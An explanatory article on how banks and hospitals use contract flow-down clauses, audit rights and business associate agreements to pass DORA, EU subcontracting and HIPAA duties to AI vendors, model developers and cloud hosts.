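# Passing a bank's or hospital's regulatory duties down the AI supply chain by contract

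## Who contracts with whom when a bank or hospital uses AI

Passing regulatory duties down the AI supply chain means using contracts to bind technology companies to obligations that the law places on a bank or hospital. The bank or hospital (the regulated institution) needs these contracts because it rarely builds the AI it uses. It buys a finished application from an application vendor. The application sends text to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. The model developer trains this model, and the model host runs it on servers and sells access to it. One company may do both. A subcontractor is any company below the application vendor on which the service depends under contract. The institution answers to its regulator for the whole service but normally has a contract only with the vendor.

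In one invented example, a bank uses an assistant for loan applications, which reads the payslips and account statements that applicants upload, lists what is missing and drafts a summary for the loan officer. In another, a hospital uses a tool that records consultations and drafts a clinical note from each one, which the doctor corrects and signs. Each institution sees one product and pays one invoice. The supply chain behind each product depends on a purchasing decision that the vendor made, quite possibly before it had any regulated customers.

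### Two ways to buy the same model

The loan assistant's vendor may call the developer's own service. Developers sell access for this purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, permits business customers to use its service "to power products and services" for their own customers. In this arrangement the developer is also the model host, but the servers may belong to another company. A 2024 copy of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List* (a subprocessor is a company that a supplier brings in to help it handle personal data) includes Google's cloud as infrastructure. A September 2026 copy from the website ConductAtlas lists the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft for all products. The internet company Cloudflare names OpenAI and Anthropic among the subprocessors for one of its own products, and notes that OpenAI runs on other companies' cloud infrastructure. The bank therefore has a contract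 with the vendor, the vendor with the developer, and the developer with a cloud company, and the applicant's payslip passes through the systems of all three suppliers.

The hospital's vendor takes the other common route, buying the model through a cloud company. It uses Amazon Bedrock, a service on which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's model into accounts that AWS alone operates, and the developer has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and completions (the text that goes in and the text that comes out). The transcript of a consultation therefore reaches AWS but not the developer. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise state that its technology gives it no access to customer content on Bedrock or on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, and that Anthropic takes no responsibility for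 either platform.

In the second arrangement, the contracts don't always form a simple chain, because they also depend on who sells the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models, so a vendor that uses one has two commercial contracts, accepting Anthropic's licence terms alongside its agreement with AWS. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, so a vendor that uses one has a commercial contract only with AWS. Alibaba's terms are licence files on a public website, and the vendor has no one to negotiate them with. Microsoft divides responsibilities in a similar way for the models it hosts itself. It acts as the data processor, the company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf, while the model's licence governs the developer's accountability for the model.

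| | Loan assistant: developer's own service | Notes tool: cloud company's service |
|---|---|---|
| Institution's contract | With the application vendor | With the application vendor |
| Model host | Model developer | Cloud company |
| Vendor's own contracts | With the developer | With the cloud company, and sometimes also with the developer |
| Next contract down | Developer with the cloud company that rents it servers | Cloud company with the developer, for the copy of the model |
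| Suppliers that handle the text | Vendor, developer, cloud company | Vendor, cloud company |

A developer that never sees the data can still decide what happens to it. AWS's *Data retention* gives an example from late 2026. As a condition of access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic requires that human reviewers be able to read what customers send. AWS does the reviewing, keeps prompts and completions for up to 30 days and shares none of it with Anthropic. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. If the notes tool's vendor upgrades from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, it has to change a setting in its AWS account before the new model will answer. From then on, AWS holds transcripts of consultations that AWS staff may read. The vendor, as the customer, can get an exemption if it qualifies. The hospital has no AWS account for this tool and will learn of the change only if its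 contract obliges the vendor to tell it.

The invoice also doesn't reliably show who runs the model. A vendor can buy Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service and pay for it on its Microsoft bill, but Anthropic operates the service under both hosting options in its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, one on Microsoft's servers and the other on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms that Anthropic is the data processor. An institution that mapped its supply chain from invoices would therefore send its questions about patient or applicant data to the wrong company. The data arrangements can also decide a purchase. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, "a big Dutch bank", refuses to use Claude through Foundry because of them. This is a single unverified remark, but the concern is understandable.

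### How a duty gets from one contract to the next

The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong defines privity of contract as the doctrine that a contract can neither give rights to outsiders nor impose obligations on them. Under this rule, the bank cannot enforce the vendor's contract with the developer, and the developer owes nothing under the bank's contract with the vendor. The rule has exceptions. When England was still debating reform, Andrew Burrows observed in *Reforming Privity of Contract* that many other common law countries had already changed the rule and that other European countries widely recognised third-party rights. An institution can sometimes use its contracts to avoid the rule, but it has to do so deliberately.

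The usual way of passing duties down the supply chain is a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to put specified duties into its own contracts with subcontractors. The law firm Tucker Ellis advises companies buying AI to demand advance disclosure of every subprocessor, a right of approval, and equivalent data protection obligations for each one. If the vendor keeps its promise, its contracts with subprocessors match its contract with the buyer on those points, an arrangement known as back-to-back terms.

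A vendor can sign the flow-down clause without being able to deliver the matching terms. Terms.Law, a lawyer's website, says this usually comes to light when a large customer insists that nobody train models on its data, and a vendor that has embedded someone else's model finds that it cannot promise this on the developer's behalf. The site's claim that developers' default terms "almost always reserve some training right" looks too strong, since Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, in the August 2025 version that AWS publishes, forbid Anthropic to train models on customer content. But the vendor still has to read its contract with the developer before it signs the one with the customer, and many will sign with the customer first.

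An audit right shows the mechanism better, because it has to pass through every contract intact. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in finance, requires such a right in contracts for technology that supports a critical or important function, an activity whose failure would materially harm a firm's finances, services or legal compliance. In the text on EUR-Lex, article 30 calls for "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the financial firm, for anyone it appoints and for its supervisor. Say the bank's lending is such a function, and the bank wants the same right over every company that handles a payslip. Three contracts then need three clauses:

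1. In its contract with the bank, the vendor agrees to let in the bank, the bank's auditors and its supervisor. It also agrees to obtain the same access from its subcontractors and to make them obtain it from theirs.
2. In its contract with the vendor, the developer agrees to let in the vendor's regulated customers and their supervisors, and to obtain the same from the company whose servers it rents.
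3. In its contract with the developer, the cloud company agrees to let in those same people.

The second clause might be missing, perhaps because the vendor accepted the developer's standard terms online years ago and those terms gave no such access. The bank could then still inspect the vendor, but not the developer, which never agreed to be inspected. Nor could it inspect the cloud company, even if that company admits bank auditors every week under other contracts, because only the developer could demand access on the bank's behalf, and it has not promised anyone that it will. The bank would have a claim against the vendor for breaking the first contract. It might win compensation or end the contract, but neither would let it inspect the developer.

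If the developer's contract with the vendor gives an audit right only to the vendor, the bank is left with a less obvious gap. It depends on the vendor to carry out the audit and to be free to report what it finds. Anthropic's Bedrock terms allow a customer to share Anthropic's confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. A bank that is the vendor's client does not clearly fit any of those categories.

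The vendor of the hospital's notes tool deals separately with AWS and the model's developer. It asks AWS who can read transcripts, and it asks the developer how the model behaves or what went into its training, through the licence if there is one. If the developer refuses all inspection, the hospital can still reach AWS, which holds its transcripts, through the vendor. In the bank's arrangement, the same refusal leaves the bank unable to reach any company below the vendor. A clause drafted for one arrangement can therefore fail to reach the intended company in the other, even when the application, model and cloud company are the same.

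AI developers' and cloud providers' terms also pass up the chain to the customer. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) make the models that this software vendor supplies through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and, where they apply, the developers' terms. DataRobot's *AI Policy* holds users to each developer's restrictions as though they had bought from the developer directly. A bank that tries to pass its duties down may find that the same documents bind it to several companies' rules on using the product. The National Law Review warns customers that the developers' terms may conflict with their own requirements, and recommends that the contract specify who is responsible when they do.

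### Why the institution keeps the responsibility

None of these clauses moves the institution's responsibility to its regulator. Article 28 of DORA leaves a financial firm that buys technology services "fully responsible" at all times for its obligations under DORA and financial services law. In the US, the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, states that using a third party "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility, which stays as great as if the bank had done the work in-house. Under *Condition of participation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a hospital's governing body is responsible for services "whether or not they are furnished under contracts", and it must ensure that contractors work in a way that lets the hospital comply with the conditions that apply to it. This section dates from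 1986 and was not written with software that drafts clinical notes in mind, but it makes no exception for software. The eCFR text for rural emergency hospitals uses the same words about contracted services.

Responsibility stays with the institution because otherwise a bank could escape regulation by outsourcing, and its supervisor would have to pursue companies it may have no power over. The institution therefore bears the consequences when a supplier will not cooperate. EIOPA's *3501*, an answer from the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor to a January 2026 question, concerns a telecoms company that doubted whether it had to accept DORA clauses, since EU cybersecurity law already regulated it. EIOPA replied that the financial firm's obligations "cannot be delegated" and that the supplier's status made no difference. The firm is in breach if it signs without the clauses, while a supplier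 that refuses them risks losing a customer.

Some scholars think this arrangement is too demanding. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a firm knows and can control the risks of its activity, and that AI supply chains undermine both assumptions. Developers know how their models fail but not how a bank will use them, and the bank is in the opposite position. Some risks appear only when components from different companies are combined. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a related tendency, in which each company takes responsibility for its own component and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) applies the point to audits, where the duty to check a bought-in model falls on the firm that neither changes the model nor sees when it changes.

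These objections are good reasons not to rely on the institution alone, but weaker reasons not to hold it responsible, and Reed and colleagues do not take them that far. They propose that the regulated firm remain the primary responsible party, while regulators also consider what the companies behind it know and control. Until the law takes that approach generally, the institution has to get most of that knowledge and control through contracts.

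### Written, enforceable and usable

When a bank claims "audit rights over the model developer", it often means that its vendor has promised to obtain those rights. That promise binds the vendor, and the developer may not know about it. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions* warns that customers' audit rights frequently don't extend to the developers of foundation models. It suggests that, as a minimum, the vendor promise either to make good-faith efforts to enforce audit rights against subcontractors or to hand over the reports that developers make available. Either promise is worth having, but a vendor can make good-faith efforts and still fail to secure an audit.

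A right is enforceable if its holder can take the company concerned to court or arbitration. Even with all three clauses of the loan assistant's chain in place, strict privity lets each party enforce its rights only against the next one along, so the bank must pursue the vendor, the vendor the developer, and the developer the cloud company. Each step takes time. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, a European customer with a dispute must generally attempt an informal settlement for 45 days before it can start arbitration in Dublin. This process is too slow to be much help to a bank that wants to know today why its loan assistant is leaking payslips.

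Some rights are enforceable but have no practical use. The hospital could win permission to inspect the developer's offices but find none of its transcripts there, because AWS holds them. The bank could send auditors who do not understand the service, which is why DORA requires firms to verify that auditors have the right skills when a service is technically complex. Or the developer could replace the model a week after a successful audit. In their guidance, the US banking agencies acknowledge that a supplier may refuse site visits or lack permission to share what a bank asks for. The bank should then document what it could not check, assess the remaining risk, and consider other evidence, extra controls of its own or a different supplier.

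## Finding the duties a bank must pass down

Before a bank negotiates with its vendor, it must work out which duties belong in the contract and which of those must also bind the companies behind the vendor. For an EU bank, DORA makes this depend on whether the bank is buying an information and communication technology (ICT) service and whether that service supports a critical or important function. If both are true, the contract needs DORA's full list of terms, and a separate regulation on subcontracting also applies. If the bank is buying an ICT service that doesn't support such a function, a shorter list is enough and the subcontracting regulation does not apply.

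### The model as an ICT service

In the text on EUR-Lex, article 3 defines ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to one or more users on an ongoing basis. It excludes only traditional analogue telephone services. The loan assistant fits, since the vendor runs the software and loan officers use it every working day. The model behind it also fits, because the application sends the text of each payslip an applicant uploads to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, for as long as the vendor keeps paying. The users can be "internal or external" and need not work for a bank, so the developer's service counts even though the developer deals only with the vendor. Under article 3, any company that provides such services is an "ICT third-party service provider", which includes the vendor, the developer and the cloud company.

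The result may be different if the vendor downloads a model and runs it itself. If it took a free copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, Alibaba would have supplied a file once and, on a plain reading of "ongoing basis", would not be providing an ICT service. A model that a cloud company runs under licence from the developer is harder to classify. The cloud company clearly provides an ICT service, but the definition leaves open whether the developer also provides one by licensing the copy and occasionally sending new versions.

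The bank has to manage the software's risk even when no service is involved. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, classes the model itself as an ICT asset in its guidance on AI and technology risk, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). The guidance treats an AI system as a combination of such assets and the infrastructure they run on, and places it within the bank's ordinary risk management. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), states more strongly that AI systems "must be fully embedded" in a bank's existing technology governance, testing and third-party risk frameworks. BaFin itself describes the guidance as voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations, and the binding duties come from DORA.

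### Whether the tool supports a critical or important function

The second test is whether a problem with the function would materially harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Under article 3, a function can qualify even without an outage, if performing it badly would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence or with other financial services law. DORA's recitals add that the term includes the "critical functions" that EU law already defines for winding up failing banks, so a bank that has listed those functions can start from that list.

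The bank's lending is the function here, and the assistant only supports it. DORA does not define "supports" and sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the bank has to decide how both terms apply before it signs, and document its decision.

The bank could reasonably argue that the loan assistant fails this test, because loan officers can read payslips themselves if it goes down for a morning, as they did before the bank bought it. But that fallback gets weaker every year. The bank will probably hire fewer people to read payslips once software does it, and eventually a week's outage would mean a week's backlog. The test's wording on defective performance is a bigger problem for the bank. Even without an outage, an assistant that regularly misreads the income of people on variable hours would put the same error into thousands of files, and lenders have legal duties to check whether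 borrowers can repay.

The loan officer's review reduces this risk but does not remove it, since an officer who has seen two hundred good summaries will not read the next one closely. BaFin similarly expects more controls on AI applications in critical or important functions than on self-service assistants that stay fully under human supervision and play no part in decision processes. The loan assistant has human supervision, but its summaries feed directly into decisions. A cautious bank would treat the assistant as meeting the second test, and the rest of this section assumes that it does.

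Suppose the same bank also gives its staff a tool that drafts internal emails, minutes and presentations. This is an ICT service for the same reasons as the loan assistant. But if it stopped working, staff would write their own emails and no customer would notice, so it fails the second test, even if it runs on the same developer's model and sends text to the same servers. The classification depends on how the bank uses the tool, so one bank can place two quite different sets of demands on the same developer.

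A tool's use can also change without a new contract. If loan officers start pasting bank statements into the drafting tool and asking for a summary, they are using it for the loan assistant's work under a contract that lacks the loan assistant's terms. BaFin observes that many financial firms already set rules on how staff may use an AI system, depending on how critical the data is and where the supplier stores and processes it. Such a rule for the drafting tool keeps its classification accurate.

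### What DORA puts into the bank's own contract

Article 30(2) lists the terms required in every ICT contract, including the one for the drafting tool. The contract must describe the services, give service levels and protect the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data. The bank must be able to get its data back in an accessible format if the vendor fails or the contract ends. The vendor must help when an incident affects the service, free or at a price agreed beforehand, and must cooperate with the bank's supervisors. The contract must also set out termination rights with notice periods and the conditions on which the vendor joins the bank's security training.

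Even this shorter list covers some subcontracted work. The contract must name the countries or regions where "contracted or subcontracted" services are performed and where data is processed and stored, and the vendor must give notice before changing them. The drafting tool's vendor therefore has to find out where the model runs. A recital states that DORA imposes no duty to store or process data in the EU.

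For the loan assistant, article 30(3) adds six further groups of terms:

- full service levels, with precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets;
- notice of any development that might materially affect the vendor's ability to deliver;
- contingency plans that the vendor has tested, and security measures that suit the bank's regulatory position;
- cooperation in threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against the bank's live systems;
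- the rights of access, inspection and audit described in the previous section;
- an exit strategy with a transition period during which the vendor keeps the service running.

The performance targets need more thought for an AI product than for most software. An uptime target is easy to write, but a limit on how often the summary may misstate an applicant's income is much harder. The vendor can keep to that limit only while the underlying model stays the same or improves.

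Article 28 also requires the bank, before signing, to carry out due diligence on the vendor, look for conflicts of interest and identify the risks, including the risk of relying too heavily on one vendor. The bank may contract only with vendors that meet appropriate security standards. It must be able to terminate if the vendor seriously breaches the law or the contract, if monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service, if the vendor's risk management proves weak, or if the arrangement prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively. For critical or important functions, the bank must also tell its supervisor about the planned contract in good time and prepare an exit plan.

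### Ten conditions before the bank signs

All these terms are in the contract between the bank and its vendor. The rules on the vendor's subcontracting are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which supplements DORA for ICT services that support critical or important functions. It has applied since 22 July 2025, according to Jones Day's *Uniform Standards for ICT Subcontracting in EU Financial Sector*.

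Under article 3(1), the bank first decides whether the vendor may subcontract such a service at all. If it refuses, it can't buy the loan assistant, because the vendor has no model of its own. If it agrees, it may sign only after determining that ten conditions are met.

Three of them concern the vendor's competence. It must be able to select subcontractors and assess their operational and financial abilities, and to take part in resilience testing if the bank requires it (a). It must be able to identify every subcontractor that supports the function, tell the bank about them and supply the information the bank needs (b). It must have the expertise, staff and money to monitor technology risk at those subcontractors (e). A ten-person start-up that built the loan assistant on a well-known model might fail the last of these, even if its product is good.

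Two conditions oblige the vendor to go back to the developer, because they concern the contracts further down the chain. The vendor must ensure that its contracts with subcontractors enable the bank to comply with DORA and other applicable law (c). The subcontractor must grant the bank and its authorities the same contractual rights of access and inspection as the vendor grants (d).

The bank must meet the other five conditions itself. It needs enough skill and resources to monitor the risks of the subcontracted service (f). It must have assessed how a subcontractor's failure would affect it (g), the risks of the subcontractors' locations (h), its concentration risk (i), and any obstacles to using the audit, inspection and access rights (j). The bank must repeat its assessment of conditions (f) to (j) periodically, but the regulation doesn't require this for (a) to (e). A change in the developer's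 terms could therefore leave condition (c) unmet between reviews, and the bank would probably learn of it only through the vendor's duty to report. The bank may use the vendor's own risk assessment of its subcontractors, but remains responsible if that assessment is wrong.

Article 1 lists the factors that determine how much work this takes. They include the length and complexity of the chain, the nature of the data, where each subcontractor and its parent company are located, whether a financial authority supervises or oversees the subcontractor, how much the service depends on a few subcontractors, and how hard it would be to move the service elsewhere. Several of these factors increase the work for the loan assistant. Its chain has three suppliers, each of which handles payslips, and the vendor has probably tuned the product to one model. A smaller bank can do a simpler assessment than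 a large one. But article 3 requires "all" of the ten conditions, so proportionality probably can't excuse a bank from any of them entirely.

### Twelve contract points and where they reappear

Article 4(1) lists what the bank's contract with the vendor must specify. In the loan assistant's chain, the next contract down is between the vendor and the developer.

| Point | What the bank's contract must specify | Must it reappear in the next contract down? |
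|---|---|---|
| (a) | The vendor is responsible for the services its subcontractors provide | No |
| (b) | The vendor monitors all subcontracted services so that it keeps meeting its obligations to the bank | Not expressly, but the vendor needs information from the developer |
| (c) | The vendor's duties to monitor subcontractors and report on them to the bank | Not expressly, but the vendor needs information from the developer |
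| (d) | The vendor assesses the risks of where subcontractors, their parent companies and the service are located | Not expressly, but the developer has to disclose the locations |
| (e) | Where the subcontractor processes or stores data, if relevant | Not expressly, but the vendor's answer is only as firm as the developer's commitment |
| (f) | The vendor's contract sets out the subcontractor's duties to monitor and report to the vendor and, if agreed, to the bank | **Yes** |
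| (g) | The vendor ensures continuity throughout the chain if a subcontractor fails | Not expressly |
| (h) | The vendor's contract with the subcontractor contains requirements for contingency plans, and related service levels | **Yes** |
| (i) | The vendor's contract with the subcontractor specifies security standards and any additional security requirements | **Yes** |
| (j) | The subcontractor grants the bank and its authorities the same access, inspection and audit rights as the vendor does | **Yes, in effect**, since only the subcontractor can grant them |
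| (k) | The vendor notifies the bank of material changes to subcontracting | Not expressly, but the vendor needs notice from the developer |
| (l) | The bank may terminate in the cases that the regulation and DORA list | No |

Only points (f), (h) and (i), on reporting, contingency planning and security, are flow-down duties in the strict sense, because they prescribe content for a contract that the bank does not sign. The law firm Linklaters singled out the same three subjects when it reviewed the draft. None of the three points requires the lower contract to copy the upper one. Point (i), for example, refers back to DORA's requirement of security appropriate to the bank's services and regulatory framework. A developer with thousands of customers will not write a security schedule for one vendor's bank, but its standard terms can meet point (i) if they name the standards it follows and those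 standards are good enough for the bank. If the developer's terms offer no service level, they fail point (h), and the vendor has to negotiate.

For the points marked "not expressly", the regulation leaves the vendor to work out how it will perform. If a vendor promises the bank thirty days' notice of changes but the developer owes the vendor only seven, the vendor may be unable to keep its promise. Condition (c) in article 3 arguably rules out such a mismatch, since a lower contract that leaves the vendor uninformed does not "enable" the bank to comply. The bank should still compare the two contracts on each of these points.

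### A promise about a company that has not signed

Point (j) is the most difficult of the twelve. The bank's contract must specify that the subcontractor "is to grant" rights to the bank and its authorities. Only the bank and the vendor sign that contract, so under privity it does not bind the subcontractor, here the developer. If the vendor has already accepted the developer's standard terms, it has to renegotiate them, as a small customer, on behalf of a bank the developer has never dealt with.

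The bank can comply with point (j) of article 4 by adding a sentence to its contract with the vendor stating that the developer is to grant the same rights. This is enough even if the developer does not know about the sentence. Article 3(1)(d) is stricter because it requires the subcontractor to actually grant the rights, and the bank has to assess this before it signs. On this reading, a bank should not sign while the vendor has only promised to obtain audit rights later, even if the wording of the contract is correct.

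The developer has to make the grant in a document that binds it. That could be an undertaking directly to the bank, or a clause in the developer's contract with the vendor if the law governing that contract lets the bank enforce the clause.

"The same" rights are also broader than a developer might expect. DORA requires that other contracts or policies not impede the use of the audit right, so if a developer agrees to audits "subject to our audit policy", the policy may undo the right the clause grants. But DORA also includes a right to agree on alternative assurance levels if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. This will matter a great deal for hosted models, where many customers' text may pass through the same machines. A developer that would rather provide an assurance report than admit inspectors has some support in the text, but it cannot impose that alternative without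 the other party's agreement.

Condition (j) of article 3 is easier to meet. It requires the bank to have assessed whether there are obstacles to audit, but does not require that there be none. A supervisor might accept some practical obstacles that the bank has recorded, such as a long notice period or a limit on the number of visitors. The bank would find it harder to describe a complete refusal as an obstacle, because condition (d) would then not be met.

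### The article that the Commission removed

The draft of the regulation went further down the chain. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the EU's banking, insurance and securities supervisors acting together, say in a short opinion that they sent the draft to the Commission on 17 July 2024. Its article 5 covered the whole chain of subcontractors behind a critical or important function. According to Linklaters, it required the bank's contract to provide for identifying the full chain and keeping that information up to date. The contract also had to entitle the bank to information from the vendor for monitoring performance, including the subcontractors' performance.

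This was less burdensome than it sounds, because banks would not have had to station their own staff at a cloud company. *The European Commission Rejects the RTS on Subcontracting under DORA*, a note from another law firm, Dillon Eustace, points out that the draft let banks rely "where appropriate" on information from the supplier.

The Commission nevertheless rejected the draft on 21 January 2025 because it decided that rules on monitoring the subcontracting chain fell outside the authorities' mandate. Article 30(5) of DORA lets the authorities specify what a bank must determine and assess when a supplier subcontracts. The opinion reports no objection to monitoring itself. The authorities did not contest the decision, and the Commission adopted the regulation on 24 March 2025 without article 5 or its accompanying recital.

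Katten, also a law firm, calls this the most significant change from the previous draft, yet expects banks to go on monitoring their chains because other rules still require much of it. That seems right, since condition (b) still requires the vendor to be able to identify all the relevant subcontractors, and points (c) and (k) still require it to report on them and announce material changes. But the bank no longer has a specific article to cite when a vendor says that it will name its own suppliers but not theirs. A large bank can insist anyway, but a small one buying a popular product could fail to get those names without an article to cite.

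Some summaries now describe the rules as stricter than they are. Jones Day correctly notes the deletion, but lists "access to real-time risk metrics" among the clauses that DORA requires. Neither article 30 nor Regulation 2025/532 requires this, so a vendor that finds it in a bank's draft contract can fairly treat it as a commercial request.

### How far down the remaining text reaches

In the loan assistant's chain, the cloud company has a contract with the developer, not with the vendor. Points (f), (h) and (i) refer to the contract between the vendor and "its subcontractors", so as worded, these three flow-down duties stop at the developer. If the cloud company's contract with the developer lacks security standards, those points do not make the vendor responsible for adding them.

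Other parts of the regulation clearly go further. Point (g) requires the vendor to ensure continuity "throughout the chain of subcontractors". Condition (b) covers all subcontractors that provide services supporting the function. Recital 1 calls it "essential" for banks to identify the overall chain, however long. Article 29 of DORA separately requires the bank to assess whether a long or complex chain would limit its own ability to monitor the function or its supervisor's ability to supervise the bank.

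Under Recital 2, banks should then concentrate on the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, including all those whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. For the loan assistant, this group clearly includes the developer and the cloud company, but not the firm that sends the vendor's newsletter. It also includes a company that stores logs of the vendor's traffic, even if the assistant would run without it, because a breach there could expose payslips.

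The recital connects this test to the register of information, the record of ICT contracts that article 28 of DORA requires every bank to keep. The register covers all ICT contracts, including the drafting tool's, and must distinguish those that support critical or important functions from those that don't. The supervisor can request the whole register at any time. Once a year, the bank also reports how many new arrangements it has made, with what types of supplier and for which functions. In their opinion on the rejected draft, the European Supervisory Authorities reminded banks that they still have to follow article 3(6) of the technical standard on the register and article 29 of DORA.

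The bank still has a practical reason to ask for names after the deletion of article 5, because it cannot complete the register entry for the loan assistant unless the vendor discloses the developer and the cloud company. A sensible contract therefore obliges the vendor to supply the names and update them. But listing a company in the register gives the bank no rights against it, so the cloud company could still refuse to answer the bank's questions.

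The audit right over the cloud company is the hardest case. Point (j) and condition (d) refer to "the subcontractor" without specifying how many contracts down they apply. On a narrow reading, the term covers only companies that contract with the vendor, as in points (f), (h) and (i). On a broad reading, it covers any subcontractor whose service supports the function, as in condition (b). The broad reading is safer for a bank to plan on and fits the purpose better, since payslips pass through the cloud company's machines and an audit that stopped at the developer would not cover those machines. Still, a supervisor that criticised a bank for lacking this right would have to rely on the recitals and the general words of condition (c), because no provision plainly extends the right to a second tier of subcontractors.

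The purchasing route changes which companies the duties reach. If the loan assistant's vendor bought its model through a cloud company, as the hospital's vendor does, the cloud company would be the vendor's own subcontractor. The three flow-down duties and the audit grant would apply directly to the cloud company, which holds the payslips. If licensing a copy of the model is not an ICT service, the developer might fall outside the rules altogether, and the bank would have to rely on what the vendor and the cloud company could tell it about the model.

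### Rules outside DORA

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, issued its statement SS2/21 on outsourcing in March 2021, effective a year later. The statement sets out the regulator's expectations and is not itself a rule. Its text on subcontractors is close to the EU's. A bank should agree to material subcontracting only if the subcontractor undertakes to comply with the applicable law and contract terms, and to give the bank and its regulators access, audit and information rights equivalent to those the main supplier grants. A UK bank therefore has the same difficulty as an EU one, because it needs an undertaking from a company with which it has no contract.

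The US interagency guidance of June 2023, which advises banks to document what they could not check, is more flexible and does not have the force of law. It describes what a bank might consider: how heavily the supplier relies on subcontractors, whether it must give notice or get consent before using one, and whether it is liable for their work. It also suggests independent audits of the supplier's relevant subcontractors, in proportion to the risk. But it does not make the purchase conditional on subcontractors granting rights directly to the bank. A US bank that cannot get those rights from a model developer can weigh the gap against the product's benefits, whereas an EU bank has to explain how it met condition (d).

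The European Banking Authority's new guidelines cover services that DORA does not. When the EBA (2025) opened its consultation on the draft, it described the guidelines as covering suppliers of non-ICT services and their subcontractors. It published the final version on 18 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). A bank should now include ICT subcontractors in its register if they effectively underpin a non-ICT service that supports a critical or important function. Suppose a bank hires a company whose staff process loan applications by hand, and the company later gives them an AI assistant. The bank is buying people's work, which may not be an ICT service even though a model now supports it. The company's model host could therefore appear in the register although the bank did not set out to buy AI.

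Morrison Foerster notes that contracts mixing the two kinds of service are becoming more common, and that firms will have to judge whether the technology element is large enough for DORA to apply. The guidelines had no effective date when Morrison Foerster wrote on 1 October 2026. They allow two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into line, and the authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines apply until the new ones take effect.

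## Finding the duties a hospital must pass down

A bank sorts its AI tools by the importance of the function they support, but a hospital has to identify which companies handle its patients' data. US health privacy law places duties on any company that handles such data on a hospital's behalf, however minor the tool. EU and UK data protection law does much the same for all personal data, so it covers the bank's payslips as well as the hospital's transcripts.

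### Following a transcript under HIPAA

The US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and its privacy and security rules are in Part 164 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to hospitals and to "business associates", the companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. *Business Associates*, guidance the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in 2002 and 2003, gives the example of an independent medical transcriptionist who works for a physician. The notes tool does a similar job with software, so its vendor is a business associate too.

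Under section 164.502(e), the hospital may give the vendor patient data only if the vendor promises in writing to protect it. Section 164.504(e) prescribes the terms of this contract, which is called a business associate agreement. The vendor may use the data only as the agreement or the law allows, must safeguard it, and must report any use that the agreement does not permit. The regulator has also already drafted a flow-down clause. In the copy of the rule in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, clause (D) requires the vendor to ensure that subcontractors handling the data "agree to the same restrictions and conditions".

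The vendor therefore signs a second agreement with AWS, which runs the model. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, section 164.314(a) applies the same security terms to that agreement as to the first. If AWS passed transcripts to another company, it would have to sign a third agreement with that company. The hospital signs only with the vendor, and Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule* confirms that the hospital needs no agreement with subcontractors such as AWS.

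| Company | What it does with the transcript | Business associate? | Whom it signs with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | Records the consultation and drafts the note | Yes | The hospital |
| AWS, as model host | Runs the model on the text and may store it | Yes | The vendor |
| Model developer, if AWS hosts the model | Receives nothing | No | Nobody, for HIPAA purposes |
| Model developer, if it hosts the model itself | Runs the model on the text and may store it | Yes | The vendor |
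| Internet carrier | Only transports it | No | Nobody |

HHS exempts the carrier because it acts merely as a conduit, like the postal service and its electronic equivalents. A cloud company can't use that exemption for data it stores. According to the National Law Review, HHS considers a cloud company that holds encrypted patient data a business associate even if it doesn't have the key.

The table assumes that every company in it will sign a business associate agreement, but hosts and developers choose which of their services to cover. The hospital also needs to know what the lower agreement permits. Upgrading to Claude Fable 5.2, for example, subjects data to AWS's 30-day retention and staff review. HHS's guidance bars a business associate from using patient data for its own independent purposes, except for its proper management and administration. It isn't clear that a review required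 by the model developer fits that exception. The hospital should ask the vendor to resolve this question, or to obtain an exemption from the review, before the upgrade.

### Why subcontractors became directly liable

From 2003 until Congress passed the HITECH Act in 2009, HIPAA regulated business associates only indirectly, through contracts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Business Associate Guidance Notes* (2021) explains. If a transcription company leaked records, the hospital could sue it for breach of contract, but HHS had no case against the company under HIPAA. If the company had passed the work to a subcontractor, the hospital normally had no contract with the subcontractor to enforce.

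The HITECH Act made business associates answerable to HHS. In 2013, HHS's Omnibus Rule put this into effect and extended the definition of a business associate to subcontractors. HHS explained in the preamble that protection should not lapse just because the company doing the work has no direct relationship with the hospital. Each subcontractor that handles the data is now directly liable, however many contracts separate it from the hospital.

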